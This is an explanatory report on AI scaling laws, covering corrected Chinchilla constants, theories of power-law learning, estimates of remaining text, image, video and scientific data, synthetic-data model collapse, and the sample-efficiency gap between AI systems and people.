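The correction did not change the advice to developers. The faulty constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, which contradicted the paper's other two methods and the ratio of 20 used for Chinchilla. The corrected constants give about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in several ways and also found that the advice remained valid. How to divide a budget between model size and data is therefore much better established than how much further loss can be reduced.

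### What later work has added

*(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that they differ in their formulas, their training setups and their methods for fitting the constants. These choices can change the conclusions. Many papers leave out details that another team would need to repeat the work. The survey offers a checklist but no procedure that guarantees a good fit.

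Other recent work questions the Chinchilla formula itself, which adds a model term to a data term, so that extra data lowers the loss of a small model by exactly as much as that of a large one. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and 100 million to 400 million tokens of unique data, which the models could train on repeatedly. Having less data hurt the larger models more, and a formula in which model size and data interact fitted the results much better. The Chinchilla formula may therefore understate how much new data helps a large model when data is scarce, though all of these models were tiny by current standards.

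*Skaling* (2026) proposes another formula of this type. On one large collection of training runs, its error in extrapolating to bigger datasets was less than half that of the Chinchilla formula. But on the same collection, the two formulas did about equally badly far outside the range of the runs they were fitted to.

That weakness matters because developers now work far outside the original range. The largest runs behind the Chinchilla formula used about 500 billion tokens, and a current training set of 30 trillion is 60 times that. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the best achievable loss did not follow a perfectly straight power law as compute grew, and left the curvature for others to study. The formula's predictions for a model trained on 300 trillion tokens therefore extrapolate from runs that used at most about one six-hundredth as many tokens.

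### Skills of falling frequency

One explanation for why loss follows a power law is that a model learns a very large number of separate skills, beginning with those it needs most often. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) call these skills "quanta" in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. A quantum might be a single fact or a method such as adding two numbers, and a model either has it or lacks it.

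Suppose we rank the skills by how often they help to predict a token, and that the frequency of the skill at rank k is

p(k) ∝ 1/k^(1+s)

where s is a positive number and ∝ means "is proportional to". Word frequencies follow a similar pattern, with a few very common words and a long tail of rare ones. If a model has learned the first n skills, its remaining avoidable loss comes from all the skills after n. Adding up their frequencies gives a total proportional to 1/n^s.

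Suppose also that a model needs to see some fixed number of examples before it learns a skill. A skill that turns up once in a million tokens then needs ten times as much text as one that turns up once in a hundred thousand. It follows that the number of skills learned from D tokens grows as D^(1/(1+s)), and that the avoidable loss shrinks as

1/D^(s/(1+s))

This is a power law, like the data term in the Chinchilla formula. The curve is smooth even though each skill is learned in one step, because it averages over many skills.

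According to the theory, the next tenfold increase in data would let a model learn skills that come up as little as a tenth as often as the rarest ones it has now. With Hoffmann's exponent for the data term, the model would have about 5.2 times as many skills as before, and with the corrected exponent about 4.3 times. The loss would still fall by only a few per cent, because each new skill is so rarely useful.

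More data would let a model learn rarer skills. Suppose a model needs 1,000 examples to learn a skill, a number chosen only for illustration. From 30 trillion tokens, it would learn skills that come up once in 30 billion tokens. From 300 trillion, it would learn skills that come up once in 300 billion, which is about as much language as 1,200 people hear and read by adulthood, on Patel's estimate of 200 million words each. Such skills might include the grammar of a language with few writers, the faults of a machine that went out of production decades ago, or the way two seldom-prescribed drugs interact. Specialists may use such knowledge every day even though it is rare in text. The calculation doesn't cover skills that the text never calls for, however much text there is.

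Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial task of 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, a network received a string of 100 ones and zeros and had to output whether the sum of three particular digits was odd or even. The three digits differed from puzzle to puzzle, and the network had to learn which ones mattered. The researchers made some puzzles much more common than others, following the power law above. With more data, the networks solved more puzzles, roughly in order of frequency. Each puzzle went from unsolved to solved quite abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly.

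This shows that the mechanism can produce a scaling law, but the researchers had built the separate skills into the task. Michaud and colleagues examined Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes trained on real text. The loss on some tokens dropped suddenly from one size to the next, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. They suggest that predicting one of these tokens draws on many skills. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since nearly any curve could be the sum of enough small steps.

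*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the theory on two further grounds. The skills that researchers extract from a model often don't match anything a person would recognise as a skill. The theory also treats skills as independent, although many depend on others, as long division depends on subtraction. If a rare skill combines several common ones, a model might need fewer examples of it than the theory assumes.

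The corrected Chinchilla constants also fit the simplest version of the theory poorly. In that version, if the exponent for model size is s, the exponent for data is s/(1+s), which is smaller. Hoffmann's constants fit this quite well. Their size exponent of 0.34 predicts a data exponent of 0.25, and the published value was 0.28. The corrected size exponent of 0.348 predicts 0.26, but the corrected data exponent is 0.366, about five standard errors above that.

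In 2026 Michaud published a scaling formula based on the same view of learning. Xu and colleagues compared it with their own formula, which also treats learning as acquiring skills but makes the limits set by model size and data blend gradually into each other. Their formula predicted the losses better, both on their own runs and on another team's results. The general idea is still useful, even though its first mathematical form looks too simple.

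### The geometry of the data

Another explanation starts from the gaps between examples. Each example can be described by a long list of numbers, so it is a point in a space with many dimensions. But real examples usually fill only a small part of that space. For instance, photographs of one chair from every side each contain millions of pixels but vary in only a few ways, such as the angle and distance of the camera. The number of ways the examples can vary is called the intrinsic dimension, d.

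A model has to estimate what lies between its training examples, and its estimates are better when the nearest examples are close. With D examples spread over d dimensions, the typical gap shrinks as 1/D^(1/d). Halving the gap takes 4 times as many examples in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten. If the error is proportional to some power of the gap, it again follows a power law in D, and it falls more slowly for data that vary in more ways.

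This picture suggests that the next tenfold increase in data would make the model a little more accurate everywhere, whereas under the skills theory it would gain new abilities one at a time. The two effects can coexist. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) presents a mathematical model in which either can dominate, depending on the structure of the data. In that model, networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel instead of finishing one before starting the next.

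Neither explanation makes it easy to calculate the exponent for a collection of text beforehand. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to do so from two measurable properties of the text.

More data lets a model learn connections between tokens that are further apart. These connections weaken with distance. If a story mentions a dragon, "fire" is more likely to appear in the next sentence, but only slightly more likely ten pages later. In a small collection of text, chance coincidences hide the weak long-range connections. This noise shrinks as 1/√D, where D is the number of tokens in the collection. If the strength of the connections falls as 1/n^b at a distance of n tokens, then the distance over which a model can use them grows as D^(1/(2b)).

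The second property is how much a longer view helps. The uncertainty about the next token falls towards a floor as the reader takes more of the preceding text into account, and Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the remaining gap shrinks as 1/n^g. Putting the two together, the avoidable loss should shrink as

1/D^(g/(2b))

On this account, more data mainly lets a model use information from further back in the text. The prediction closely matched the curves of models that the researchers trained on either simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 or Wikipedia articles. Both collections are small, and the derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use everything within its current reach. But the exponent is derived from the text itself, without being adjusted to fit the curves.

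### From loss to ability

It isn't obvious that a 4 per cent fall in loss makes a model better at the things people want it to do. Branwen argued that small falls can matter a great deal, and the comparison between Gopher and Chinchilla supports him. On web pages from the Pile, a public collection of text, Chinchilla's loss was 0.667 bits per byte, 3.5 per cent lower than Gopher's 0.691, and Chinchilla scored more than 7 points higher on MMLU.

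However, a small drop in loss does not improve all abilities equally. Xu and colleagues found a training method that lowered the loss of their largest model from 3.347 to 3.317, a drop of less than 1 per cent. The model's score rose by 10.2 points on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about short passages, but by only 2.2 points on SciQ, which has science questions. Its scores rose on only six of the eight measures.

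The average loss is a coarse measure because it counts every token, including commas and the second halves of common phrases. In the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues found that most tokens already had a loss close to zero, and that a minority with losses of 5 to 10 bits each made up most of the average. An exam question may depend on a handful of these hard tokens, so two models with the same average loss could differ on those tokens and get different exam results.

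Researchers also disagree about whether abilities appear suddenly. Several teams reported tasks on which small models scored no better than chance, but scores rose sharply in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. For example, an arithmetic problem may have a ten-digit answer that counts as correct only if every digit is right. Steady improvement on individual digits can then look like a jump in the share of problems solved. A model that gets each digit right 80 per cent of the time solves 11 per cent of the problems. At 90 per cent per digit it solves 35 per cent, and at 99 per cent it solves 90 per cent.

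This explains many of the jumps but probably not all of them. In the experiment with 500 puzzles, Michaud and colleagues saw abrupt improvements on single puzzles even in the loss, which reflects partial progress. Loss on some of the tokens they examined in Pythia also improved abruptly, though a gradual change can look abrupt when there are only seven model sizes to compare. Whatever causes the jumps, a forecaster can't tell from a score stuck at zero how near the next improvement is, even when the average loss is falling exactly as the formula predicts.

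*AI in 2030*, an Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, argues that once a task starts to show substantial progress as developers scale up, performance tends to keep improving predictably. It does not expect scaling trends to predict when progress will begin on tasks that have shown none yet. The report's evidence concerns computing power as a whole, and training data is only one part of that, so it cannot show how much an ability would improve from more data alone.

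### Other kinds of data

All the constants above describe text, mostly in English, with some computer code. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on two narrower collections, one of web pages and one of code, and again found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. They took this as a sign that their results do not depend on the dataset, but they tested only how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. They did not show that a given increase in data lowers the loss as much for code as for English, and there is little reason to expect that it would.

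Even among texts, a lower loss on one kind does not guarantee a lower loss on another. Chinchilla predicted nearly every part of the Pile better than Jurassic-1, a model with more than twice as many parameters, but Jurassic-1 did better on mathematics problems and discussions among users of the Ubuntu operating system. The exponents can also differ. Cagnetta and colleagues measured g, the exponent for how quickly longer context reduces uncertainty, as 0.325 in the simple stories and 0.265 in the Wikipedia articles.

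The differences could be far greater between text and telescope images. Each kind of data has its own irreducible loss, and if most of a recording is noise, a model may reach that limit early, after which more recordings add nothing. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares training to taking a picture through a telescope, where a wider lens and a longer exposure sharpen the picture only if the incoming light carries an image. The Chinchilla formula therefore cannot support Steinhardt's forecast about stars and genes. For each new kind of data, including proteins and genomes, researchers have to train a series of models, fit a new curve, and then check separately whether the lower loss has produced any knowledge people can use.

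## How much data is left to learn from?

Public human writing is the only kind of training data that AI developers could plausibly use up within a few years. Private messages, video, genomes and telescope images exist in larger amounts, but it is much less clear how much a general model would learn from them. Developers also train models on text written by other models, which increases the supply of text without adding facts about the world.

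### Counting the public text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known estimate, which the team revised heavily in 2024. They first estimated the number of pages in Google's index from the number of search results for individual words. If a word appears on one web page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The team repeated this for 100 words and got a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95 per cent interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

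Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied the average length of a page, about 7,000 bytes of plain text. A token takes up about 4 bytes, so the central values give

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The team's own figure is 510 trillion, presumably because they simulated the whole range of each quantity instead of multiplying the central values. Their interval runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, and most of that uncertainty comes from the page count.

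As a check, they also calculated the amount of text on the web from how much people upload. Using statistics from large platforms, they estimated that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They scaled this by the number of internet users in other years and added up the results, which gave 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including the parts that search engines cannot reach.

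Much of this text is of little use for training. Based on experiments with filtering, the team judged that developers could use between 10 and 40 per cent of web text, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance. In one of those experiments, models did best on a tenth of the original text, and adding the rest seemed to help no more than repeating the best tenth. Repetition is the other adjustment. The team assumed that several passes over the same text could be worth three to five times as much as a single pass. If a fifth of the text is usable and repetition triples its value, the result is

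510 trillion × 0.2 × 3 ≈ 300 trillion tokens

In a summary of the revised paper, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate the effective stock at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. About 100 trillion of those tokens are distinct, and the rest are repeats.

### The forecast

To estimate when developers would use all of this, Villalobos and colleagues examined about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. Training sets had grown about 2.4 times a year, and the largest held around 10 trillion tokens. The team combined this trend with a forecast of computing power. At 6 operations per parameter per token and the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of C operations pays for

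D = √(20 × C / 6)

tokens. The two methods give similar answers until about 2030. Their median date for a training run that uses the full stock is 2028, at about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, and the 80 per cent interval runs from 2026 to 2032. Many developers train small models on extra text, because small models are cheaper to run. If they used five times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla rule suggests, the date would move to 2027, and at a hundred times to 2025.

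The size of the stock has little effect on the date it runs out. When demand grows 2.4 times a year, doubling the stock postpones exhaustion by less than ten months. But new judgements about which text is usable can change the estimated stock by far more than a factor of two. In 2022 the team counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and predicted that developers would use it all by 2024. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages can train models better than hand-picked sources, which raised the estimate fivefold. They also showed that models can benefit from training on the same text more than once, which raised it by a further factor of two to five.

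### How the forecast has held up

For a year after the revision, disclosed training sets grew at almost exactly the predicted rate. Epoch AI's table of models lists 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3 in April 2024 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025, 2.4 times as many. At that rate, the largest sets would have passed 100 trillion tokens by the middle of 2026. But Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash was trained on 48 trillion, little more than half of them text alone, and DeepSeek V4 was trained on fewer. The table also lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but without explanation, and a smaller model that OpenAI released the same day has 23 trillion.

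The slowdown may exist only among developers that disclose how much data they use. Epoch AI has also published higher estimates of past growth, 2.7-fold and 3.7-fold a year, which would put the disclosed datasets even further below the trend.

In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expected the amount of human-written data used in training to grow more slowly, because developers were moving computing power to reinforcement learning, which needs much less such data. It forecast that training runs could use all public human text before 2030, but that data as a whole would not run out if either synthetic data or other modalities proved useful enough. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a hundredth of the amount at which public human text would run out. The computing power used in training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and at that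 pace a hundredfold increase takes a little under three years.

Heads of AI companies disagree about how close the limit is. In 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic estimated a 10 per cent chance that a lack of data would stall progress. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, later said that AI training had "exhausted basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge", according to TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*. Taken literally, Musk's claim is hard to reconcile with the estimates, since 100 trillion distinct usable tokens are twice what Xiaomi used. It is more plausible if he meant only text that is both good and easy to get.

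The market for text suggests that this part is scarce. About 79 per cent of large news sites now block the programs that AI companies use to collect pages, according to Exame's *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026). News Corp has announced licensing deals worth about $400 million, and Reddit earns about $60 million a year from access to its discussions. 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese trade press report, describes AI companies buying second-hand books in orders of 1,000 to 1 million. An estimate based on Google's index includes pages whether or not their owners permit training on them.

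Paying people to write more would not help much. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Unpaid writing can decline. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, programmers posted more than 200,000 questions a month on the site Stack Overflow. Two years later they posted fewer than 50,000, according to *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. Many now ask a chatbot instead, and those exchanges don't become public pages.

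Some kinds of text will run short well before the total does. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists medical text, mathematics, good code and languages other than English among these. Chinese makes up only 1.3 per cent of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. If that share applies to the 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web, fewer than 7 trillion of them are Chinese, before any filtering.

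Using the rest of the public text would lower a model's loss only slightly. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, increasing the training data from 30 trillion tokens to 300 trillion cuts the total loss by less than 1 per cent. A model might still learn many rarer skills, though fewer than if all the added text were new, because most of the 300 trillion tokens are repeats.

Villalobos and colleagues calculate that even after a developer has used all the text, with the data fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models could still bring gains for another three to six years, though progress would slow and the computing power required would rise rapidly.

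### Private text

Villalobos and colleagues roughly estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook hold about 1,000 trillion tokens in total, and that messaging apps such as WhatsApp hold about the same. For the platforms, they took a few large sites and divided the amount of text on each by its share of web traffic. This gives a total of 3,000 trillion tokens based on Facebook and 580 trillion based on Instagram.

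The messaging estimate assumes 100 billion messages a day on Meta's apps, averaging 5.66 words each. The team converts this to 4.5 tokens per message, but at 0.8 words per token it should be about 7, so the true amount may be more than 50% larger than estimated. The correction hardly affects the forecast, because by the team's calculation, platforms and messages together would delay running out of data by only about a year and a half.

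The companies that store this text can collect it cheaply, but other developers can't easily get it, even by paying. The companies are rivals, so no single training run is likely to include it all. Training on it would also breach users' privacy and invite lawsuits. Messages of five or six words are probably poorer teaching material than web pages, because they show how people chat but rarely explain anything to a reader who doesn't know the context.

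### Pictures, video and measurements

To compare pictures with text, Villalobos and colleagues converted pictures into an equivalent number of tokens. One earlier study put the information in an image at three tokens or more, while the programs that convert images for AI models often use hundreds. They used a geometric average of about 30. They estimated that people take one to two trillion pictures a year, and that ten years of pictures equal about 300 trillion tokens, roughly the same as the effective stock of text.

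For video, they counted each second as one picture. People upload 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, which is nearly a trillion seconds a year, and YouTube accounts for about 7 per cent of internet traffic. The paper gives a total of 1,350 trillion token-equivalents for the web, but its stated assumptions lead to a number three times as large:

0.95 trillion seconds × 30 tokens × 10 years ÷ 0.07 ≈ 4,000 trillion

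The published total matches a rate of 10 tokens a second, perhaps left over from an earlier draft.

The rate at which pictures and video are converted into tokens matters more than this slip. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that pictures and video would barely change their forecast. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI used the conversion methods that developers already apply, and found that they might increase the public stock of data tenfold or more. A developer can always get more tokens from a photograph by cutting it into smaller pieces, but that doesn't add any information to the photograph.

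A model almost certainly learns less from a byte of video than from a byte of text. A second of ordinary online video takes up a few hundred thousand bytes, but the team values it at 30 tokens, or about 120 bytes of text. That may be too high, because much of the useful information may be in the speech, which comes to at most four or five tokens a second. But video is easy to produce. Manufacturers made 7 billion camera sensors in 2020, and if all of them recorded for a year, they would capture about a thousand times as much video as the web now holds.

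Robot recordings are much harder to get, since people don't make them in everyday life. A company has to buy robots and often pay people to steer them, or pay people to wear cameras while they work with their hands. At 30 tokens a second, a million hours of recordings would yield only about 0.1 trillion token-equivalents. Matching Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens would take more than 330 million hours, and if operators earned $20 an hour, their wages alone would cost nearly $7 billion. A robot company may not need nearly that much, because an hour of recorded attempts to grip a wet cup may well be more useful to a robot learning that task than any number of web pages about cups.

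Genome sequencing and astronomy produce the largest totals. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2015 forecast that sequencing would generate between 2 million and 40 million terabytes a year by 2025. Steinhardt's figure for genomics, 0.1 exabytes a day, is near the top of that range. At 4 bytes a token, genomes and telescope data come to about 10¹⁸ tokens, a thousand times the team's estimates for text, images and video. Steinhardt expected far more from astronomy alone, possibly because he counted signals that observatories discard before storage.

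Even a thousandfold increase in supply would last less than eight years if training sets grew by a factor of 2.4 each year. Most of these bytes also repeat one another or record noise. Any two people's genomes are about 99.9 per cent identical, laboratories read each stretch of DNA many times to catch errors, and much of a telescope image is dark sky. Villalobos and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown such data to be useful for training language models, and they could not say whether it would be a lasting source for general models. Access also varies, since observatories often publish their images but hospitals can share a patient's genome only as far as the patient has consented.

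| Data | Estimated amount, in trillions of tokens or token-equivalents | Who holds it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on the indexed web | 510 (effective stock about 300) | Website owners; copies in public archives | Quality, copyright and blocked crawlers |
| Text on closed platforms | about 1,000 | Social media companies | Privacy, rival owners |
| Instant messages | more than 1,000 | Messaging companies | Privacy, very short texts |
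| Images | about 300 | Phone owners, websites and platforms | Unclear how many tokens an image is worth |
| Video on the web | 1,350 as published; about 4,000 on the stated assumptions | YouTube and other platforms | Few useful bits per byte |
| Robot and first-person recordings | about 0.1 per million hours | Robotics companies and laboratories | Equipment and wages |
| Genomes and telescope data | about 1,000,000 | Laboratories, hospitals, observatories | Repetition, noise, patient consent |

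### Text written by models

Synthetic text is cheap to produce and already plentiful. By early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly generating about 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. Training on such text risks what researchers call model collapse. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that when each generation of a model learns from text generated by the previous one, the output turns into nonsense within a few generations.

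The main cause is that rare things drop out. Suppose an unusual expression appears in one sentence in a million, and a model writes a million sentences to train its successor. There is a 37 per cent chance that the expression will not appear in them. If it doesn't, the next model isn't trained on it and is very unlikely to produce it. Common expressions survive, so each generation's writing is more uniform than the last. *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까*, an article in the South Korean newspaper 아시아경제, compares this to photocopying a photocopy.

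Numbers behave the same way. If each generation fits a bell curve to n numbers drawn from the previous generation's curve, the variance shrinks on average like this:

new variance = old variance × (1 − 1/n)

With 100 numbers per generation, about 37 per cent of the original variance is left after 100 generations.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected in 2024 that this result depends on throwing away the human text at every step. When they kept the human text and added each generation's output to it, the models did not collapse. The rare expression then stays in the training data even if the models fail to reproduce it. Keeping the human text is also closer to what developers do, since they have no reason to delete the books and old web pages they already have.

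Keeping the human text requires knowing which text is human, which is hard to tell on recent web pages. In an experiment on rewriting, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues used only pages archived before 2023 to limit machine-written text in their human sample (*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, 2026). Over time, this cutoff will exclude more human writing.

Roberts and colleagues had a model rewrite web pages as mathematical explanations, lists of questions and answers, tables or tutorials. They then trained other models on various mixtures of originals and rewrites. Rewriting uses computing power that could otherwise go to training, so they counted both:

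C = 6 × N × D + 4 × M × R × D

N is the size of the new model, D the number of training tokens, M the size of the rewriter and R the share of tokens that are rewrites. If both models are the same size, writing a token takes two thirds as much compute as training on it.

When original text was plentiful, the best share of rewrites for predicting general text rose from under 10 per cent at the smallest training budget to 32 per cent at the largest, 10²² operations, where it lowered the average loss from 1.061 to 0.983 bits per byte. The new model also predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better than its rewriter did, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training budget, so a model can outperform the rewriter it learns from. For mathematics and code, training on rewrites alone eventually worked best, but some of the benefit probably came from collections of mathematics and code that the rewriter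 had trained on and the new models had not.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They used only 5 billion tokens of web text and trained the rewriter on those tokens alone. The rewriter was no larger than the models that learned from its output. A model with 3 billion parameters began to get worse after three passes over the originals. But at every size up to 3 billion parameters, models trained on a mix of originals and rewrites beat the best result from originals alone, even though the rewrites added no new information about the world. A current training set of 30 trillion tokens is 6,000 times larger than this one, and the benefit may not be the same at that scale.

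A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, explains why rewriting can't add facts. Let W be the state of the world, T the original text and S the synthetic text that a model makes from T alone. Then

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; T)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. If no page records where a certain ship sank, a model can write a million pages about shipwrecks without revealing the place, though it may invent one.

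The theorem limits what is in the text, but a model learns only part of what is there. If a model needs many examples to learn a fact, and the fact appears only a few times in the original text, rewrites can supply the missing examples and express the fact in more useful forms. A page that gives a chemist's name followed by her discovery provides practice in predicting the discovery from the name. Rewriting it as a question about who made the discovery, followed by the answer, provides practice in predicting the name from the discovery. A table can collect ten figures that were scattered over several pages, so that a model can more easily learn how they are related.

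Mathematics is a special case because a theorem can be unknown to every mathematician even though it follows from the axioms and adds no information beyond them. AlphaGeometry, a system from Google DeepMind, trained entirely on synthetic geometry problems and solutions. Synthetic data work well there because a program can check whether each step follows from the ones before. In medicine, by contrast, researchers can't deduce whether a drug damages the liver from what is already written, so they have to test it.

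## Why do AI systems need so much more data than people, and can the need be reduced?

When good text runs short, developers can try to make models learn more from the text they have. An adult has heard and read roughly a hundred-thousandth as many words as a current training set contains, so a learner can manage with far less. Some researchers attribute AI systems' greater need for data to a basic flaw in today's methods, while others blame unfair comparisons and the way developers choose to train. In experiments on small datasets, researchers have cut the need for data about fivefold by using far more computing power, and one company claims a tenfold reduction. No known method comes close to learning from as little data as people do.

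### Patel's argument

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, published in June 2026, Patel argues that low sample efficiency is the central weakness of current AI. A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs less data to reach a given level of performance. Patel doubts that sample efficiency has improved much in recent years and thinks most progress has come from more and better data.

Some of his examples concern learners that already know a great deal. A person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but robots trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still cannot do complex, open-ended work. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors, but AI companies pay hundreds of experts for each skill they want a model to have, even for tasks like tidying up Word documents. The model may then attempt a single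 practice task hundreds or thousands of times.

Patel uses these examples to help answer the objection that evolution gave people a head start. If pretraining only made up for evolution, he argues, a pretrained model should pick up its next skill about as quickly as a person does. He also argues that the human genome is too small to hold a trained brain. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, while the parameters of the largest models take up terabytes. The genome actually holds about 0.75 gigabytes, because each of its 3 billion DNA letters is one of four and so carries two bits.

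The genome argument rules out people being born with a large store of facts, but it is weaker against the idea that they are born with good expectations, which can take little information to specify. A few lines of code can make a program treat a cat on the left of a picture like a cat on the right, so it doesn't have to learn about cats separately in every position. A small genome could save a learner a great deal of data in the same way. Patel allows for this when he suggests that evolution produced good settings and goals for learning.

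He does not think the weakness will keep AI from making money. A developer can spread the cost of training one model over billions of uses, so even very wasteful training can be profitable. He expects people to keep an advantage in jobs that regularly present unfamiliar problems, and would bet on higher demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026. AI companies hope that automated researchers will find a more efficient way for models to learn.

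### How much would a bigger model help?

Making AI models larger may be enough to let them learn from as little data as people do. Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain has 100 to 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each synapse counts as one parameter, the brain may be ten or twenty times the size of the largest AI models, though developers rarely disclose how big those are.

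Patel uses the Chinchilla formula, with its model term A/N^α and its data term B/D^β, to argue that growth would not be enough. Suppose a developer has split a fixed computing budget between model size N and training tokens D in the way that gives the lowest loss. Shifting a little computing power from one to the other then brings no gain, which means that

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The model term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two add up to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. Now let the model become infinitely large, so that the model term disappears. The developer can cut the data until the data term alone has grown to the old total. Because that term varies as 1/D^β, the amount of data falls by a factor of

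(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With Hoffmann's constants, making a model infinitely large would reduce the data it needs for the same performance by a factor of about 8.5, which Patel gives as roughly 10. With the corrected constants, the factor is 7.1. An infinitely large model could then match Chinchilla with about 200 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, but that is still 800 times as many words as the adult in Patel's comparison has heard and read.

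Making a model larger reduces the data it needs by more if the original model was small and trained on extra text to save running costs. By the corrected formula, an infinitely large model could match a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 30 trillion tokens while using one fifty-fifth of the data. It would still need about 2,000 times as many words as a person does.

A more serious doubt is that the formula fits poorly when data are scarce, as Xu and colleagues found. In their own formula, model size and data share a bracket. Fitted to their 20 combinations of model size and dataset, with N and the number of unique tokens U both in billions, it reads

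L = 0.306 + (39.3/N^0.796 + 92.4/U^0.697)^0.179

The same steps work on the terms inside the bracket. At the best split, the model term is 0.697/0.796 times the data term, and removing it reduces the data needed by a factor of

(1 + 0.697/0.796)^(1/0.697) ≈ 2.5

The Chinchilla formula gives 4.6 when fitted to the same runs. The coupled formula strengthens Patel's case because it leaves less to gain from size alone. The comparison is rough, because it treats training compute as proportional to N × U, whereas these models passed over their data between 16 and 64 times. The largest model also had only 1.4 billion parameters, so extending the formulas to infinite size is a long extrapolation. Still, neither formula gives any reason to expect that current kinds of models will reach human sample efficiency just by getting larger.

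### Is the comparison fair?

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a June 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that most of the gap between how much data AI systems and people need disappears after accounting for prior knowledge, learned simulation, model size and the rewards that evolution built into people.

In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much people rely on prior knowledge by asking them to play a simple platform game. People finished the normal version in under two minutes. Other versions replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks, disguised which surfaces could bear weight, gave things with the same function different appearances, or turned the whole game on its side. When the researchers hid the main visual clues about objects all at once, people took more than 20 minutes. They explored almost at random, and many resorted to memorising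 moves. Most of the changes barely affected a learning program tested on a smaller game, because it had no prior information about what objects such as ladders are for.

So people learn a new game quickly largely because they already know about ladders, keys and falling. Trained language models benefit from prior knowledge too. They can often use an unfamiliar notation after seeing one example in a conversation, although they don't retain it after the conversation ends. But people had only one childhood in which to learn whatever evolution did not supply, and a childhood contains far fewer words than a training set. The experiment shows that comparing an adult with an untrained network on a single game is unfair, but it does not explain how the adult learned so much from one childhood.

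The evidence for the part about simulation is stronger. A system can learn a world model, an internal representation that predicts the results of actions, and then practise using those predictions. EfficientZero V2, which Shengjie Wang and colleagues published in 2024, learns Atari video games this way. It records its play and trains a network to predict how the game will respond. Before each move, it uses the network to simulate several actions, focusing on the promising ones. Later it reanalyses old recordings with the improved network to learn more from them.

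After about two hours of play per game, EfficientZero V2 had a median score of 1.29 across 26 games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the human reference scores 1. Its mean was 2.43, raised by very high scores in a few games, and it beat the human score in only 15 of the 26. It scored 62,000 in Asterix, where the human score was 8,500, but 100 in Private Eye, where the human score was about 70,000. It tends to do well in games where points come often and quick reactions matter, and badly in games where a player has to explore for a long time before earning any points.

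Dreamer 4, a system from 2025, learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the real game during training. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, it outperformed earlier systems that had used a hundred times more data. It needed the players' key presses for only 100 of those hours to learn most of what each action does. Chatbots' reinforcement learning has no general simulator like the one Dreamer 4 built of Minecraft, and building one is much harder for a hospital ward or a business negotiation than for Minecraft.

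The post's best example of the effect of model size is self-driving cars. The model that steers a car has to fit into the car's computer. Tesla's computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each. That is less than a thousandth of the number of synapses in the driver's brain. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its software. Under the Chinchilla formula, enlarging a model can save the most data when the model is small and its dataset is huge. Nobody has established that driving follows a similar formula, but if it does, a car with a much bigger computer might need far fewer miles of driving data.

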